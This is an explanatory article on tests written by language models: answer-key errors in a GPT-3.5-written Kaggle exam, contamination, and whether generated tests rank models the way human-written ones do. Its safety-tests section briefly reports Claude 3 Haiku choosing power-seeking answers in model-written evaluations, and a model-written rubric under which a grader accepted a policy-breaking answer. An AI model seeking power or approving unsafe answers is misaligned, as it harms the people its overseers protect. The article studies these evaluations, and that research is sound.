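In the second row, the bias persisted even though the student learned from a model that had itself learned from the judge, rather than from the judge directly. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming. It should therefore matter less when a judge only compares a short answer with a reference answer, as in answer matching, than when it decides which of two essays is better.

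None of this gives a test-taker an advantage on a multiple-choice exam with a fixed key. In a further result that does concern test-takers, a small classifier could tell from a student's responses which of the three large models had trained it, with 82.4% accuracy compared with 33% for guessing. The students had evidently picked up recognisable habits. The study links these mainly to style and format, so it doesn't show that students also inherit factual mistakes.

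### Exam-style questions as training data

Questions in the format of the Kaggle exam have also become training data for reasoning models. The items in the dataset with the question about a monastery on Mount Athos came from a collection that Venkatesan, a developer, posted on Hugging Face under the exam's name. The collection has about 6,680 rows and was last updated on 8 August 2023, while the contest was still running.

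There is no evidence that these items came from the hidden test, and their subjects suggest that they did not. They include a Japanese pop album, a French maker of railway wagons and the marathon at a military sports event. Some items have identification numbers from 0 to 199, which fits the 200 published questions, and the rest have none. If the rest are the 6,500 or so questions that the entrant Radek generated, the total would be about 6,700, close to the actual size. The items are most likely imitations made by entrants, though the match in size is only circumstantial evidence.

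Guha and colleagues compared 14 sources of science questions, one of which appears to be the same collection. They drew 31,600 questions from each source, repeating questions when a source had too few. DeepSeek-R1 wrote new answers, even for questions that already had a key, and the researchers trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on each source's questions and answers. The Kaggle-style source came tenth. The model trained on it averaged 35.2% on two science benchmarks, compared with 45.3% for the model trained on questions from organic chemistry textbooks. Mixing only the two best sources worked better than mixing more, so the Kaggle-style questions probably didn't reach the project's final dataset.

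Because the answers are replaced, this training doesn't directly teach the errors in GPT-3.5's answer key, but it can introduce new ones. On a question about how much the Philippine film *Milan* earned, the key gives 130 million pesos and DeepSeek answered 120 million. On another, about when the third edition of a role-playing game appeared, the key gives 1997, but DeepSeek chose 2007 because that would have been the game's twentieth anniversary. GPT-3.5 presumably had a passage that stated the answer, while DeepSeek worked from memory, so on questions like these a weaker model with the passage may well be more reliable than a stronger model without it.

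Two hundred of the exam questions have been public since 2023, along with GPT-3.5's answer keys, so any later model may have trained on them.

### The ceiling set by key errors

If 10% of the keys are wrong, a solver that is always right scores 90% in plain accuracy. Similarly, if one model's answers serve as the key for an existing test and 80% of them are right, a perfect solver scores 80%.

Wrong answer keys make solvers look increasingly alike as they approach the ceiling. Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong, and two solvers never choose the answers those keys mark as correct. If one solver is 98% accurate on the remaining questions and the other is 99% accurate, they score 88.2% and 89.1% overall. The first makes twice as many real mistakes but loses only about 8% more marks.

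It also becomes easier for the weaker solver to rank first, because a small lead in accuracy doesn't take much to cancel. By the score formula for wrong keys, when a tenth of the keys are wrong, a nine-point lead in agreement with the wrong keys cancels a one-point lead in accuracy on the sound questions.

| Stronger solver's lead on sound questions | Extra agreement with wrong keys that cancels it |
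|---|---|
| 10 points | 90 points |
| 5 points | 45 points |
| 2 points | 18 points |
| 1 point | 9 points |

A modest resemblance to GPT-3.5 could easily change how today's best models rank on the same exam. It could seldom have done so when the exam was new, because solvers then differed widely.

A score well above the ceiling is a warning sign. If a solver scores $S$ when a share $e$ of the keys are wrong, it must have matched at least

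$$m \geq \frac{S-(1-e)}{e}$$

of them. A score of 95% with 10% wrong keys means that the solver matched at least half of the wrong keys, even if it made no mistakes on the others. If it was only 97% accurate on the sound questions, it matched 77% of the wrong ones.

The ceiling is less definite in practice. Some faulty questions have two equally good answers, and a solver that chooses between them at random earns half the points on those questions. If 4% of the questions have wrong keys and another 6% have two good answers, a faultless solver would average 93%. The error rate is also an estimate, often uncertain by a few points, so a score of 92% on a test with an estimated 10% of wrong keys is only weak evidence that the solver agreed with some of them. A score of 97% would be hard to explain without such agreement.

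That agreement could come from having memorised the test, from training on the generator's output or from a misconception that both models learned elsewhere. Testers can partly distinguish these causes by rewording the questions that have wrong answer keys and shuffling their options. A solver that had memorised the items should then choose the keyed answer less often, while one that shares the generator's misconception should still choose it.

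### Keys that go out of date

A correct key can also become wrong. GPT-3.5 worked from Wikipedia text written no later than 2023, some of which describes things that change. For example, a key giving the number of known moons of Saturn would now be outdated, because astronomers have added more than a hundred since then. If a share $d$ of the originally correct keys is now outdated, the ceiling falls to $(1-e)(1-d)$. If 10% of the keys were wrong at the start and 2% of the others are now outdated, the ceiling is 88.2%.

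Older models have an advantage when the answer key is outdated, because they learned the same facts as the model that wrote the questions. A newer model may lose points for giving an up-to-date answer. So may a system that searches Wikipedia, depending on whether its copy is from 2023 or from this year. Even the answer to the shower-curtain question could change if another explanation became the most popular.

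This is probably a small problem for the Kaggle exam as a whole, because definitions and physical laws rarely change within a few years. It would be worse in a test of medical guidance or current technology. Test makers can largely prevent it by putting a date in the question, as in "How many moons of Saturn were known in August 2023?"

### The missing scores

Nobody seems to have published exam scores for models from 2025 or 2026, which would show whether recent models have reached or passed the exam's ceiling. One obstacle is that the contest bans internet access, which rules out models available only through a company's servers. Anyone can test those models on the 200 published questions, but not on the 4,000 hidden ones.

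Comparable scores are also hard to find for other exams in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote all the questions and answer keys. MMLU-Pro is still in use, but it is only a partial substitute because most of its questions and keys came from existing tests. A recent model's MMLU-Pro score is therefore weak evidence of how that model would handle GPT-3.5's mistakes.

### Retiring, re-keying or verifying the test

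The cleanest solution is to replace an old test with a new one. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from thirteen public competitions in physics, chemistry and biology, including the international physics and chemistry olympiads of 2025 and 2026. People wrote these questions, and many are too recent for most models to have seen in training. The questions need long answers with marks for each step, which makes grading expensive. Zhao and colleagues therefore used model judges and compared their scores with those of olympiad medallists on answers from five models. Two strong judges came within one point of the medallists' total scores. This is encouraging, but a judge could still favour models trained on its own output, and the new questions will also enter training data.

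Correcting the keyed answers keeps the old questions and lets testers rescore earlier solvers, if someone saved their individual answers. Stronger models can propose the corrections, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a test of 4,000 five-option questions has 400 wrong keyed answers, and two checking models each answer 90% of the questions correctly. The testers change a keyed answer whenever both models choose the same different answer.

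If the models' mistakes are independent and random, this corrects 324 wrong keys and spoils nine correct ones. If both models instead miss the same 5% of questions and, as on MMLU, choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it corrects 340 keys but spoils 108, so about a quarter of the changes introduce errors. Experts should therefore decide each disputed case, which would mean reading about 450 questions here instead of 4,000.

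The models and experts checking the questions should have the source passage. Without it, they may replace a correct detail with a plausible guess, as DeepSeek did with the film's earnings. It also helps if the checking models come from companies whose products aren't being compared.

Testers can save work by reporting results only on questions that experts have verified. The experts should check a random sample of questions, not just those that one model got wrong. A few hundred verified questions are enough to distinguish solvers of clearly different ability, but distinguishing 98% accuracy from 99% takes about 1,100 if the solvers' mistakes are independent. Testers can also use the old answer key to report scores on the questions that failed verification. If one solver matches that key much more often than others of similar ability, it has probably learned the test or shares the generator's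 mistakes.

Only the organisers can check the hidden questions in the Kaggle exam or correct their answer key. Everyone else has 200 questions that have been public for three years, on which a score of 95% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Outsiders would do better to stop using these questions to rank new models, though they can still use them to see which models repeat GPT-3.5's errors.

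## Whether model-written and human-written tests agree

A model-written test can rank models correctly even if it has weak distractors and errors in its answer key. The direct way to check whether it does is to give the same models a human-written test on the same subject and compare the results.

### Rebuilding part of MMLU

*YourBench* compared its cheap Wikipedia-based tests with MMLU in seven subjects, including astronomy, virology and international law. Several models write questions from each passage. The system then checks the quotations that support each answer, groups questions with nearly the same meaning, and keeps one from each group. In a separate check on newer documents, three annotators judged each of about 2,000 questions, and a majority found roughly 85% of them clear, sensible and answerable from the source. The annotators didn't check whether the distractors were wrong.

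Eight models took both versions. The table gives averages computed from their published subject scores, because several averages in the paper are miscalculated.

| Model | MMLU | Generated version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
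| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

The generated and human-written versions rank the models in the same order, but this is probably partly luck. On the generated version, second to fourth place are about half a point apart, as are fifth and sixth. Each average has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, although some of this error cancels when comparing models that answered the same questions. If the models within each of those two groups were really tied, both groups would match the human-written order by chance one time in 12.

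The paper also reports a much lower rank correlation, 0.30, across all 56 combinations of model and subject, but this figure mixes differences between models with differences between subjects. Within any one subject, the published scores give rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.98. The best score in social science was 92% on MMLU and 52% on the generated version, while in virology seven of the eight models did better on the generated version, possibly because so many of MMLU's virology questions are faulty. The generated test therefore preserved the order of the models quite well, but it would be a poor guide to which subjects a model is good at.

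### BenchMaker

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchMaker, which generates benchmarks without needing source documents. The user describes the test in a few sentences, and a language model (GPT-4o mini by default) lists topics and ways to make questions harder. For each question, the model writes five candidates, using some of its hardest earlier questions as examples, and a program keeps the candidate whose wording differs most from those examples.

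The generator checks its work at each step and starts the question again if it finds an error. It also answers the finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the answer key, it compares the reasoning behind the two answers and picks one. The question's difficulty rating is the share of attempts that don't match the key.

Twenty-one models took both the generated and the existing tests. The table shows Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other.

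| Existing test | Questions from a plain prompt | BenchMaker |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.654 | 0.931 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.867 | 0.969 |
| HellaSwag | 0.844 | 0.946 |

BenchMaker's average rank correlation was high, at 0.967, compared with 0.833 for Silencer, which mixes several generators. But MMLU-Pro and HellaSwag both contain many model-written options, and agreement was lowest on MATH, the only fully human-written test. GPT-4o mini wasn't one of the 21 models, so we can't tell from the correlations whether it would have had an advantage on a test it wrote.

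With a plain prompt, the correlation with MMLU-Pro was already 0.867, which suggests that much of the agreement is easy to obtain. Agreement also doesn't require accurate answer keys. In mathematics, the last steps of BenchMaker made the questions harder and raised the correlation from 0.851 to 0.931, while the score for key accuracy, which o3-mini judged relative to MATH, fell from 0.987 to 0.922.

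Yuan and colleagues checked 80 BenchMaker questions by hand and found three with wrong answer keys and three that were confusing. These six were 7.5% of the questions checked, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 16%. o3-mini had flagged only three of them.

The argument that wrong answer keys can't change which of two models is ahead holds if both models match those keys equally often. It can fail if the weaker model matches them more often because it resembles the model that wrote the test. If 7.5% of the keys are wrong, matching them about 12 percentage points more often cancels a one-point deficit in accuracy on the sound questions.

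### What a high correlation can hide

For $n$ models without ties, the rank correlation that both teams report, Spearman's $\rho$, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places on the two tests. Four models can finish in 24 orders, so two unrelated tests would match perfectly one time in 24. With eight models the odds are one in 40,320, which rules out pure chance for the MMLU reconstruction.

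But almost any test that tracks general ability will order models better than chance when the models are far apart. The eight models ranged from a small one released in 2023 to one ten times its size from 2024, and BenchMaker's 21 included the tiny phi-2 and DeepSeek-V3. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.85 between DROP, which tests reading and arithmetic, and BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, although neither was meant to reproduce the other.

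Suppose six models take a human-written test and a generated one.

| Model | Human-written | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 87% | 77% |
| B | 85% | 80% |
| C | 72% | 66% |
| D | 60% | 55% |
| E | 45% | 41% |
| F | 30% | 28% |

The Pearson correlation is 0.997 and the rank correlation ($\rho$) is 0.943, yet the tests rank different models first. With more models, the order of the top few affects $\rho$ even less. If two tests ranked 21 models identically except that the top five were in reverse order, $\rho$ would still be 0.974, slightly higher than BenchMaker's average.

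With real benchmarks, too, two measures can correlate strongly but disagree about which models are best. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that scores on some benchmarks correlated at 0.8 or more with how well models later performed as reward models, but the top models on the two measures overlapped relatively little. A high correlation can also hide one unusual model. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), models' results on synthetic and expert-labelled proofs correlated at 0.89, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking did much worse on the synthetic ones.

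Human-written tests don't agree perfectly about close models either. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, derives the agreement to expect between two independent tests of the same ability. For $k$ models and $N$ items per test, the expected value of Kendall's $\tau$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left[\operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{|\Delta_{ij}|\sqrt{N}}{2\sigma}\right)\right]^2.$$

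Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the true gap between two models, $\sigma$ is the spread of scores on single items, and erf is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. When models score about 85% and each test has 500 items, two sound tests would almost always rank two models ten points apart in the same order. For models one point apart, the tests would agree only 56% of the time with 500 items and 85% of the time with 5,000.

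*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) shortened 70 benchmarks in four ways and found that half the items ranked models much as the whole benchmark did, with an average $\rho$ of 0.969. BenchMaker's 0.967 is about as high, even though its items are new. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) looked only at recent models that were close together in the upper half of the ranking. Pooled results from eight established benchmarks predicted which of two such models would do better on a ninth just 70.6% of the time. It would be unfair to expect a generated test to do much better, but anyone who uses one to choose between two leading models should expect it to be wrong fairly often.

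### Ten recent models

In a much harder comparison, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*EvalBuilder*, 2026) asked five models to build short, cheap substitutes for two expensive benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks from real software projects) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks). Each builder had 16 hours to write about 50 tasks and a scoring program. It could see how seven recent models had done on the original benchmark and revise its test to match. The researchers then ran the finished test on those seven models and three others.

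The ten substitutes each ordered between 41% and 69% of the pairs of models correctly, with an average of 53%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rank correlations ranged from −0.19 to 0.59. With ten models, a correlation needs to reach about 0.65 to be unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's SWE-bench substitute correctly ordered 70% of the pairs among the seven familiar models, but only 14% of the pairs that included a new model.

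These results aren't directly comparable with the MMLU ones. A single task in the original benchmarks can take a model hours, and a short question may not measure the same ability. Fifty tasks are also few for separating strong models. But the builders knew most of the ranking they were trying to reproduce, an advantage that someone writing a test in a new subject doesn't have.

### Exams taken by students

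Students don't learn from the same web crawls as the generator, so their results provide a check that doesn't depend on how much models resemble each other. Examiners usually report two figures for each question. Difficulty is the share of people who answer correctly, so a higher figure means an easier question. Discrimination shows how well the question separates strong from weak candidates:

$$D = \frac{U-L}{n},$$

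where $U$ and $L$ are the numbers of correct answers in the strongest and weakest groups, each with $n$ people. If 24 of the top 27 students and 12 of the bottom 27 answer correctly, $D$ is 0.44. Examiners generally want at least 0.2 or 0.3.

Damor, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, gave 100 dental interns 30 questions by teachers and 30 unedited questions by Claude Sonnet 5. Two outside experts found no errors in either set's answer key. Claude's median question was easier, with 84% of interns answering correctly, compared with 71.5% for the teachers'. Its questions also discriminated less between stronger and weaker interns, by 0.16 on average (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.27). In five of Claude's questions, each wrong option drew fewer than 5% of the interns. Ten specialists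 who tried to tell the two sets apart were right 29% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

*Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* found a similar gap among 159 medical students. Mean discrimination was 0.19 for the model's questions and 0.29 for the human-written ones. Three of the model's questions had negative discrimination, so weaker students did better on them than stronger ones, which can indicate a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

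The differences are usually smaller when people select or guide the model's questions. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items*, reviewers screened GPT-4o's candidate questions and asked for new ones on two of 24 topics. Students answered 67% of the GPT-4o questions correctly, compared with 65% of the human-written ones. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* used a version of GPT adapted with lecture slides and old exam questions. Its questions had a mean discrimination of 0.08, close to the 0.09 for the teachers' questions, but neither set separated students well. The studies also differ in subject, model and teachers, so the smaller differences can't be attributed to human involvement alone.

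Riehm, Nanji and colleagues (2026), in *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, reviewed 15 earlier studies, most of which tested ChatGPT 3.5, a version of the model that wrote the Kaggle exam. They found no significant difference between model-written and human-written questions in difficulty or discrimination. But each comparison used only two or three studies, and the confidence interval for difficulty ran from model-written questions being 8 points harder to their being 20 points easier. They rated the certainty of all this evidence as very low. In four studies of ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard, experts judged about 73% of the questions correct (57% to 87%). The rate on the Kaggle exam may well have been higher, because GPT-3.5 had a passage to work from for every question.

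A question so easy that every candidate answers it correctly doesn't help rank them, whether they are people or models. The results on distractors (the wrong options) are harder to apply to models, because a model might choose an option that no dental intern would.

### Safety tests

Agreement between rankings matters less in many safety tests, because the score is meant to measure how often a model behaves in a certain way. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write questions about traits such as a desire for power. The answer key marks the answer that would display the trait, and the score is the share of questions on which the tested model gives that answer.

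Researchers later re-examined 24,500 of these questions, which covered 16 traits. People had written about a third of the questions. If both kinds of question measured the same trait, a model should have displayed it about equally often on each, but the rates differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. The largest gap was for power-seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

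Part of that gap may come from errors in the answer keys. The researchers found that the keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were inverted, which turns a rate of 12% into 88%. Some of the model-written options also included hints such as "(CORRECT)". The human-written questions weren't a reliable standard either. Both sets contained confusing or irrelevant questions, and a model acting as judge gave the human-written ones an average score of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones.

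With a newer generator, the researchers reduced the gap to 2 or 3 points, but only after telling it which topics the human questions covered. So some of the original disagreement came from the choice of topics. They left those instructions out of their final version because the human questions had also missed important topics. A model-written test can therefore agree closely with a human-written one because both omit the same topics.

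More recent safety tests often use models to rewrite real messages. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), seven people compared rewritten prompts with real ones and often mistook the rewritten version for the human one. That shows the prompts sound natural, but not that they kept their original meaning. *VEILED-SH* (2026) had models rewrite forum posts about self-harm as messages to a chatbot or search engine. Two reviewers rated 270 of the results 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness, but estimated that about 10% no longer conveyed the same severity, even though all had passed automated checks. The 10% figure is rough because the reviewers agreed only moderately about which ones had failed.

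Models can also write the scoring rules, which seems riskier. In *RubricBench* (2026), human graders chose the better of two answers 92% of the time with rules written by people and 61% of the time with rules written by a model. In one case, the model's rules rewarded following the instruction literally, and the grader accepted an answer that broke safety policy.

### When agreement is enough

A hospital choosing among 20 models to answer questions about its own procedures can reasonably use a generated test to eliminate the weakest half, since even flawed tests tend to rank models the same way when the gaps between them are large. Its staff could then write questions to test the remaining models. A developer could similarly use a generated test to check that a smaller version of a model hasn't become much worse. In both cases, it matters little if the test occasionally swaps two closely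 ranked models.

A generated test can rank models in the same order as a human-written test but give them different scores, so agreement in rank doesn't justify a pass mark. Qwen2.5 72B scored 84.8% on part of MMLU and 73.3% on the generated version, so with a pass mark of 80% the model would have passed only the first. For a safety test, where the score itself may determine whether a company releases a model, experts need to check the questions and answer key directly.

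An overall correlation also doesn't show which of two leading models is better, particularly if one is related to the model that wrote the test. Test makers could report agreement separately for models within a few points of each other, and include some models that nobody used while building the test. Those figures would be lower than 0.969, but more useful to someone choosing between leading models.
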